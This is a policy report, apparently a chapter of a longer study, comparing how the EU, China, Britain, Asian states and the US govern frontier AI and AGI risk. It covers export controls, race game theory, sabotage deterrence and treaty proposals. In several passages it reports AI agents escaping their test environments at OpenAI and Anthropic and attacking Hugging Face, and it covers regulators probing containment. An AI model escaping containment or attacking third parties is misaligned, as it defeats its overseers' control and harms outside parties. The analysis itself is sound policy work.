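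### Does the Manhattan Project comparison hold?

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. OpenAI was reportedly seeking almost that much from investors in September, so a rich state could afford a project of this size. But buying OpenAI at its reported valuation would cost about 40 times as much as the Manhattan Project, and the US Constitution requires compensation even if the government takes the company by force.

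At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, most of them building and running plants whose purpose they didn't know. An AGI project would depend on a much smaller number of researchers, who already work for competing companies and know what they are making. It would also take over an existing industry, which the Manhattan Project did not have to do in 1942. Hospitals and banks now use the models that a national project would absorb, and someone would have to keep those services running.

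The Manhattan Project's secrecy was less effective than its reputation suggests. By the time Vice President Harry Truman became president in April 1945 and learned the full details, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union for years. A spy in an AGI project could do more damage than Fuchs, because stolen model weights are a finished product, whereas Soviet engineers still had to build a bomb from the information they received.

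An AGI project would differ most from the Manhattan Project in the clarity of its aim. The test of 16 July 1945 showed that the bomb worked, whereas experts can't agree whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Even the Manhattan Project's purpose changed along the way. It began out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several of its scientists later blamed mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress for its lack of caution. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, recalls that the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned once it was clear that Hitler would not get a bomb. Other scientists signed Leo Szilárd's petition, which asked the government to offer Japan public terms of surrender before using the bomb. The project continued without Rotblat, and the petition had no effect. A government that starts an AGI project to beat China should therefore write down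 at the outset what it will do if China turns out to be far behind, because later too many contracts and careers will depend on the project continuing.

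## The approaches of the European Union, China and other states

Most governments couldn't take over a frontier developer because none is based in their country. Nearly all of these companies are American, and the best Chinese developers are three to eight months behind, according to assessments from mid-2026 cited in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). Other governments have to influence companies that are mostly based abroad.

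| | AGI in official texts | What binds developers | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Absent from the AI Act, which covers "general-purpose" models | The AI Act | The AI Office, for general-purpose models |
| China | In a 2023 Politburo statement and in city plans | Registration and labeling rules for public services | The Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Britain | A long-term risk in the 2021 national strategy | General laws, such as data protection | Existing regulators |
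| South Korea | A research goal, but not a legal category | The AI Basic Act | The Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Japan | Not a legal category | A promotion act without penalties | The central government, through guidance |
| India | Not a legal category | Data-protection law | The Data Protection Board |

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and applies to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act never mentions AGI. The closest it comes is a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, that mentions models copying themselves or training other models.

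Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks, and biological and nuclear incidents among the risks.

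The act doesn't explain how to assess a risk like loss of control, so the Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Providers must show that they comply with the act, either by following the code or in some other way. The Commission's list of signatories includes Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign and complained that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" (Kroet, 2025). TechInformed found no Chinese companies among the first signatories. The act binds any of these companies that offer models in the EU, whether or not they signed the code.

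The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can respond to a problem in increasingly forceful ways:

1. Hold a "compliance dialogue" with the provider. The European Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice".
2. Formally request information.
3. Demand access to the model and evaluate it. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, this can include access to source code.
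4. Require the provider to reduce a risk.
5. Restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

The office can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a hypothetical developer with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, which is 200 times New York's largest fine. If the developer thinks it has a 50% chance of paying, the fine deters violations that would save it up to $300 million.

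The office has few people to do this work. In the spring of 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the office. The European Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control, recursive self-improvement and whether people can still monitor new models. For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement begins later, in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

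### What the simplification package changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It mostly delayed another part of the act, the rules for "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants. Those rules will now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the rules for AI built into regulated products will start in August 2028. A guide to the changes, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, notes that the package did not remove any duty already in force, so frontier developers gained little from the delay.

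The package also gave the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that this includes cases where one company makes the model and another company in the same group makes the system. OpenAI therefore deals mainly with one regulator for ChatGPT instead of 27. This was a sensible change, because many national governments weren't ready. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which office would act as its contact.

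### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

The office had also begun asking about the agents that escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

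Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the office has asked developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments they can't escape. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

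On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Four months into enforcement, the Commission has asked the companies many questions but has not fined them or restricted their models. That is slow for an industry that releases a new frontier model every couple of months, but faster than California's attorney general could have acted under SB 53, which didn't cover the break-in.

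### Would the AI Act catch an AGI used only inside a company?

If a company builds an AGI and never sells it, but uses it to design its next models, whether the EU's AI Act applies depends on whether the AGI counts as a model (the trained network) or a system (a model together with the software that lets people use it). The act covers a model once its provider "places it on the market" in the EU. It covers a system once the provider sells it there or "puts it into service", which includes using it in-house.

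Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, uses this distinction to argue that the act covers internal deployment. A model can't do much research until a company connects it to code, data and computers, which makes it part of a system. If staff in the EU then use the system, the company has arguably put it into service there. One of the act's recitals treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system that is in service. The duties for general-purpose models would therefore apply to an AGI that engineers used in Paris or Dublin, even if the company never offered it to customers. They might also apply if the AGI ran in America and only its results reached the European staff.

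There are several arguments against this reading:

- The act exempts research, testing and development that happen before a provider sells a model or puts it into service.
- It exempts AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because research aimed at a future product wouldn't qualify.
- The same recital excludes a model used for "purely internal processes", as long as these aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could rely on this sentence, but the Commission could answer that an AI that designs the next product is essential to it.

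Pistillo concludes that the question is still open. The act would probably not cover an AGI that stayed entirely in the United States, because it applies only where there is some connection with the EU. If the AGI's developer later sold it in Europe, the code of practice would require the company to describe how it had used the model to develop others, but by then the AGI might have been designing its successors for a year.

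The exemption for testing also complicates any case about this summer's incidents, since the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers had questioned in October whether the act covers such research. Lawmakers could settle the question by naming internal use in the act, as California did in SB 53.

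### China

China regulates AI through several narrow instruments rather than one general law, and most of them apply to services offered to the public. The most important are the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023. They require a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

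The technical standard behind the assessment, published in 2024, requires a developer to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Registration works much like a license, so China formally controls releases more strictly than the United States or the EU. But most of the 31 risks in the standard concern the content of answers, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and false information. A model that gives acceptable answers might well pass even if it could break into a power company's network.

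The interim measures expressly exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They therefore would not cover an AGI used only inside a Chinese company, whereas the EU's rules exclude such a system less clearly.

Since September 2025, binding rules have also required providers to put visible labels on certain AI-generated content and hidden markers in the files. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added provisions on AI.

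China's official documents on AI safety go further than its law. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that AI might one day copy itself, acquire outside resources and attempt "to seize control from humans". A second version followed a year later. Both are guidance, and companies face no penalties for ignoring them.

In its economic policy, China's central government mainly promotes the use of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the current five-year plan (2026–2030) call for fully implementing AI Plus and improving AI law, but set no target for reaching AGI.

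In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to its risks. The phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", so its meaning in English depends on the translator's choice. Beijing's city government used the same phrase a month later in a plan to support local developers.

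Chinese companies are less ambiguous about AGI than their government. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has named it as his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. These statements show what the companies want, and perhaps what they think investors want to hear. They are weak evidence that the central government is racing to AGI, as Americans who favor a Manhattan Project usually assume it is. Published plans can't rule out a secret program, but the government measures success by adoption and appears to have other priorities.

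### Britain, South Korea, Japan and India

In its 2021 national AI strategy, the British government promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Five years later, Britain still has no law on frontier models. The Labour government announced in July 2024 that it would legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it postponed the bill in 2025. Regulators instead use their existing powers to apply five principles, including safety and fairness. The principles have no legal force of their own, and AISI tests models only if their developers agree. A developer in London must therefore obey data-protection and consumer law but has no specific duty to prevent loss of control over its models.

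South Korea's AI Basic Act, enacted in January 2025, took effect on 22 January 2026. It has separate rules for "high-impact" AI, used in areas such as health care, and "high-performance" AI, which it defines partly by a threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below this threshold, a weakness it shares with California's. Some foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

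Japan's AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force on 1 September 2025, is mainly meant to encourage AI research and use. The government can ask companies for information, issue guidance and disclose that a company has not complied, but the act contains no fines or criminal penalties. Publicity may work fairly well on Japanese companies that depend on official goodwill, but it is less likely to influence a foreign laboratory.

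India has chosen not to pass a general AI law for now. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are voluntary and propose a national database of AI incidents and a safety institute. They mention loss of control as a risk but set no rules for it. Developers have binding duties under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, although the government is still phasing in the main ones. These duties concern personal data, so they would do little about a model that could hack. India's priority is access to AI, and its national AI mission pays for computing, datasets and training.

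### Scoring two of these states

Prabhakar and colleagues designed their framework to compare such different approaches. An evaluator collects all of a country's official AI policies up to a fixed date and scores them from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified) on 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and social and economic benefit. The evaluator has to cite a provision for every score. If the evidence is missing, the criterion gets no score instead of a 1.

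The table scores South Korea and Japan on four of the criteria. These scores are rough illustrations and don't come from Prabhakar and colleagues, whose method also divides each criterion into smaller parts.

| Criterion | South Korea | Japan | Reason for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | 3 | 2 | South Korea has duties for high-performance AI, while Japan relies on general guidance |
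| Clarity | 4 | 3 | South Korea's act defines who is covered in more detail |
| Enforceability | 4 | 3 | South Korea can impose fines, while Japan can only disclose noncompliance |
| Innovation | 4 | 4 | Both governments pay for research and computing |
| Average | 3.75 | 3.0 | |

South Korea scores highest, as expected for a country with a binding law. But the score gives it credit for having a fine, regardless of whether the fine is large enough. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $20,000 about every half minute. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that their framework measures what policies provide on paper and doesn't estimate whether anyone enforces them or whether they work.

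The weights also hide what matters most for AGI. Each category counts for 20% of the total, and enforceability is one of six criteria in its category, so it counts for 3.3%. The one-point difference between South Korea and Japan on enforceability would change their overall scores by only 0.03. A country with no safety provisions at all and perfect marks for everything else would score:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2 out of 5

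Prabhakar and colleagues publish the category scores separately to expose such gaps, and those scores, rather than the total, are the ones to use when judging readiness for AGI. The framework also leaves out a country's chips, companies and market size. That is reasonable for judging policy, but it means a high score doesn't show whether a foreign developer would have any reason to listen to the country's government.

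### What a country without a frontier developer can do

Even a country without a frontier developer can make foreign developers obey its rules if they want its customers. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and brought it back about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a check on users' ages.

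Controlling market access works less well for small countries and expensive rules. Suppose a developer makes an annual profit of $1 billion in the EU and $20 million in a small country, and complying with either's rules would cost $50 million a year. It will comply in the EU and leave the small country. A small country can avoid this by copying the EU's rules, because the developer will already have paid most of the cost of complying. But controlling market access doesn't protect a country from models abroad, since an agent that escapes in California can attack a hospital in a country where it was never sold.

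Some countries control supplies that AI developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make memory for AI systems. A threat to cut off supplies would be taken seriously, but it would also hurt the country's own exporters and invite retaliation. Bargaining for something modest, such as early access to new models for the country's testers, would be more realistic.

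Electricity gives a country less power over developers than it seems to. By the earlier estimate, a training run of 10^26 operations takes 57 million chip-hours. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, the run needs:

57 million hours × 1.4 kW ≈ 80 million kilowatt-hours

At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $5 million, a small part of the $114 million cost of renting the chips. Cheap power alone therefore won't make a developer accept strict rules. A quick connection to the grid might, since many developers are waiting for one. In exchange for the connection, a government could require a data center to report its large training runs. The developer could still train its most sensitive models elsewhere, but officials would learn about some runs they would otherwise miss.

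A country can also employ its own evaluators. They can test a model whose weights are public without anyone's permission, and can check things that American testers may neglect, such as whether safeguards work in the local language. Singapore has built a testing and reporting toolkit, AI Verify, and published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. Both are voluntary. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil-society groups, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, asked EU leaders to develop the means to check developers' claims about compute and test results, because the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

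Testing a model takes much less computing power than training a rival one. Japan's public supercomputer ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 advanced chips, and at the speed assumed earlier it would need about 13 months to complete one run of 10^26 operations, even with no other users. India's public computing portal offers more than 38,000 chips, which could in theory finish in about two months, but they are of different types and spread across providers, which makes them poorly suited to a single large run. Pooling computers, as European countries do through EuroHPC, is more useful for safety research and for adapting open models.

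Alliances can make up for some of these weaknesses. Ten countries like the small one in the example would together be worth $200 million a year to the developer, enough to make it accept rules that cost $50 million. They could also share testers and warn each other about incidents. But each member could attract investment by offering a developer easier terms than the others, so the group would need a common rule and a way to detect violations. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter urges the EU to support it.

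## Export controls and international agreements

A government that slows its own developers suffers all the disadvantages of the delay but gets only part of the safety benefit, because a dangerous system built abroad can still reach it over the internet. How cautious a country can reasonably be therefore depends on what its rivals do. For AGI, this mostly concerns the United States and China, which together have nearly all the leading developers.

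### The race as a game

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between racing to AGI and holding back. The table gives A's payoff first, in illustrative numbers.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. In this situation, called a prisoner's dilemma, promises to hold back are unreliable because each state gains by breaking them.

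That table treats racing as safe. Now suppose that each racing state adds a probability p of a catastrophe that costs both states 20. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 20p, holding back while the other races is worth −20p, and if both race, each gets 2 − 40p. With p at 8%, the payoffs are:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −1.6, 2.4 |
| A races | 2.4, −1.6 | −1.2, −1.2 |

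A still races if it expects B to race. But if B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, so restraint by both is stable once they reach it. A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 40% likely to. The game becomes this kind, called a stag hunt, when p passes 5%. Above 10%, holding back is better whatever the other state does.

These results depend on what leaders believe about the risk. If Washington puts p at 8% and Beijing puts it at 2%, Beijing will race, and Washington will race because it expects that. The results also depend on the size of the prize. If racing alone brought 10 instead of 4, A would prefer to hold back alongside B only if it put p above 35%. A president who thinks that whoever gets there first wins everything would therefore be hard to persuade to hold back.

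Verification can change the game even if both states think the risk is small. At a p of 2%, a state that secretly breaks an agreement gets 3.6 if nobody notices, but only 1.2 if the other side finds out in time and races as well. If v is the chance of detection, keeping the agreement is better when:

3 > 3.6 × (1 − v) + 1.2 × v, or v > 25%

Inspectors who would detect one violation in three are therefore sufficient, provided the other state can still catch up. If a lead of a few months is decisive, inspectors also have to detect violations quickly.

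### How the chip rules work

The United States has so far put more effort into staying ahead in AI than into reaching an international agreement. Since October 2022 it has required licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. The rules also apply to many chips made in Taiwan and elsewhere, because the factories use American technology.

The rules rate a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming it would refuse licenses to export such chips to China. It now considers applications case by case if the TPP is below 21,000 and the memory bandwidth is below 6,500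 gigabytes per second. An independent American laboratory must test the chips first, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). President Trump also put a 25% duty on U.S. imports of similar chips.

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them in data centers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, requires a license for chips going to any data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China. It also requires licenses for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling. Shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them.

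Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold for "significant" is a total TPP of 12 million across linked data centers. That is about 760 H200s. H200s do arithmetic at the same rate as H100s, so at the speed assumed earlier, 760 of them would take ten months to perform 10^25 operations and more than eight years to perform 10^26. Chinese developers can still rent enough chips for experiments or a modest model, but not for a large training run. Data centers that were already over the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

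The evidence that the controls slow China down is indirect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes China's own chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Yet the best Chinese models trail American ones by only three to eight months, and nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls.

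Chips probably matter less for any single training run than for a developer's other work, such as running thousands of agents and experiments and serving customers. Export controls can therefore limit the scale of Chinese AI without preventing China from having a model near the frontier. They also give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent reported few Chinese orders even for the H200 chips that the US now allows, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

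### The Nvidia hearings

Any estimate of the controls' effect also depends on how many chips have leaked through them. In the first week of December 2026, Congress tried to find out. Its inquiry centered on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes the warning signs about Megaspeed. In October 2023 the United States extended its export rules to Chinese-owned companies everywhere. Three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore entity, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then committed to become its main customer. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not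 sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent 12 hours with House members on 1 December. He had written in a prepared statement that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, a Republican committee chair, came away accusing the company of "willful blindness". Lawmakers also asked Huang about a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Huang said he hadn't believed that she was a spy.

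The next day the lawmakers questioned Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. Representative Gregory Meeks said that Huang had told them Teter was in charge of export compliance, but that Teter said it wasn't really him (*Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026)). On 3 December Huang told the Senate that he had probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some chips to China. He didn't say how many had gone to Megaspeed.

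At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $1 billion buys about 33,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations. A single successful front company could therefore supply enough chips to train a frontier model, if its owners also had the methods.

Even after the November rule, companies can still legally sell advanced chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, and McGuire thinks Megaspeed may have received some through the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. He expects Congress to pass stronger controls by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking machines.

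Huang argues that shutting American suppliers out of China helps Huawei grow and spreads Chinese technology. He may be right in the long run. But if the next three or four years are decisive for AGI, delaying China now is worth more to the United States than market share in 2035. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 should find his argument much more persuasive.

### Distillation and Chinese open models

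Chinese developers can also make up for scarce chips by distilling stronger American models. In distillation, a developer collects another model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an "industrial" scale.

According to the agencies' joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies ...* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), the six companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They used proxies called "transfer stations" to get around geographic restrictions, and they shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They designed some requests to draw out the models' reasoning. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' strategy and think the Chinese government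 probably knew about it.

The data is attractive because it costs little. A company that bought 10 billion tokens at $10 per million would pay $100,000, less than a thousandth of the price of the chip time for a training run of 10^26 operations.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in November. The American agencies also call it legitimate and useful in research, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competitors, and the use of proxies suggests that the Chinese companies knew this. Sources disagree about how much distillation helps. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

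If the American official is right, the usual argument against slowing down becomes weaker. A company that learns mostly by imitating American models will struggle to overtake them, and it would slow down too if American companies released fewer improvements. But if distillation is a minor factor, Chinese developers could keep making progress on their own.

Chinese models are also spreading within the United States. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. According to The Record, their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this adoption a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive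 infrastructure, and building up American open models.

A company that runs a Chinese model's downloaded weights on its own servers doesn't have to send any data to China. The remaining dangers are flaws hidden in the neural network, which are hard to find, and dependence on a foreign supplier's next release. It is therefore sensible to keep such models out of power stations, but a general ban would make many small companies pay more for little extra safety.

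### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that can't keep up with a rival in developing AI might try to stop the rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. They reason that a country about to gain sole control of superintelligence would threaten every other country's survival, as would a country that lost control of it.

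Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this threat of sabotage "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt training runs, then openly attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centers. In the first payoff table, a state no longer gains by racing alone if the other state has more than a 25% chance of wrecking its project and leaving it with nothing. The three want states to make these threats clear in advance and to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

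Nuclear deterrence works partly because governments can detect a missile launch. Progress toward AGI is much harder to detect, especially when it comes from better methods instead of bigger data centers. OpenAI needed days to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a foreign intelligence service can't rely on detecting a breakthrough in time. It might also wrongly conclude that one had happened and attack.

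Nobody has defined the point at which a rival should strike, either. Because capabilities grow steadily, a rival could attack too early and hit an ordinary business, or wait so long that the attack might fail. Sabotage may only delay a developer that keeps copies of its weights elsewhere. A strike on a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could also start a war between nuclear powers, which would be worse for both than any outcome in the first table.

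Supporters can answer that states will attempt sabotage with or without approval, so governments should plan for it. Cyberattacks have also become cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network for $168, although no defenders were watching. Hendrycks and his co-authors are probably right that states will be tempted to sabotage a rival, but it is much less certain that the resulting standoff would be stable.

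### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. It also said that both sides had agreed to use "Super Intelligence", Trump's term for AI. But the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless in itself, but it suggests that the two governments could struggle to agree on a treaty that has to define superintelligence.

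Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two sides would also share testing methods through the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

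According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This extends an understanding from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

None of these agreements limits AI development, so neither side has to give anything up. The incident channel could still be useful. If agents that escaped from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might assume that Washington had ordered the attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. To make the channel work, the two governments should first agree on a short list of events that each must report, perhaps starting with any escaped agent that reaches the other's territory.

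### The United Nations and the Millennium Project

Talks between two governments exclude other people whom a catastrophe would harm. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarizes research each year but may not prescribe policy. Both bodies deal only with nonmilitary AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, with the United States voting against the appointments.

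A panel without powers could still affect the outcomes in the payoff tables by bringing governments' estimates of p closer together. To do this, it would have to persuade the intelligence services and science advisers of states that distrust each other, and American opposition makes that harder.

The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, has proposed a stronger system. Its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* reports that the project first put 22 questions to 55 AGI experts from the United States, China, Russia, Britain, the EU and Canada. It then invited a larger group to assess 40 possible rules and five models of global governance. The second phase was a "real-time Delphi", an online survey in which participants can read each other's comments and revise their own answers until it closes.

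The project counts 335 participants from 65 countries, but about a third of those who signed in answered nothing, as The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) discloses. Those who did answer rated the five models as follows:

| Global model | Share rating its effectiveness high or very high |
|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, helped by narrow AI systems | 51% |
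| A UN AGI agency that shares some work with other international bodies | 47% |
| AGI that emerges from many developers and that nobody owns | 45% |
| The most powerful chips in a few centers under international supervision | 42% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% |

The sample wasn't random, and even a random sample of about 225 answers would have a margin of error of six or seven points on each figure. The third model is also nearly the opposite of the second. The participants were divided, and their answers don't favor any one design.

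The project recommends combining national licensing with a UN convention. A developer would have to prove to its national government that an AGI was safe before receiving a license. The UN agency would certify each country's licensing procedure instead of examining every AGI itself. Independent inspectors would make unannounced visits, and software built into the AGI would report on it continuously. The agency, working with governments, could interrupt the supply of chips and electricity to serious repeat offenders.

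This division of labor is practical, because governments already have police and courts and the UN doesn't. But only 39% of participants rated national licensing 9 or 10 out of 10 as part of the design, and 29% gave that score to continuous auditing by built-in software. The highest-rated feature was an off switch for an AGI that breaks its rules, at 70%. The system would cover only nonmilitary AGI, so a government could avoid it by giving its project to the defense ministry. The study advises the UN to learn from how nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties are verified, but the biological treaty has no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after signing it.

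The project's director, Jerome Glenn, later chaired an expert panel on AGI for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. The panel included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese scholar Lan Xue. In 2025 it recommended a UN convention on AGI, an observatory to give early warning, and a study of whether to create a UN agency. The Assembly hasn't adopted such a convention.

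### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most detailed draft treaty comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of superintelligence. Their November 2025 proposal would have the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids any training run above 10^24 operations. Members would move any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities. A group of 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations.

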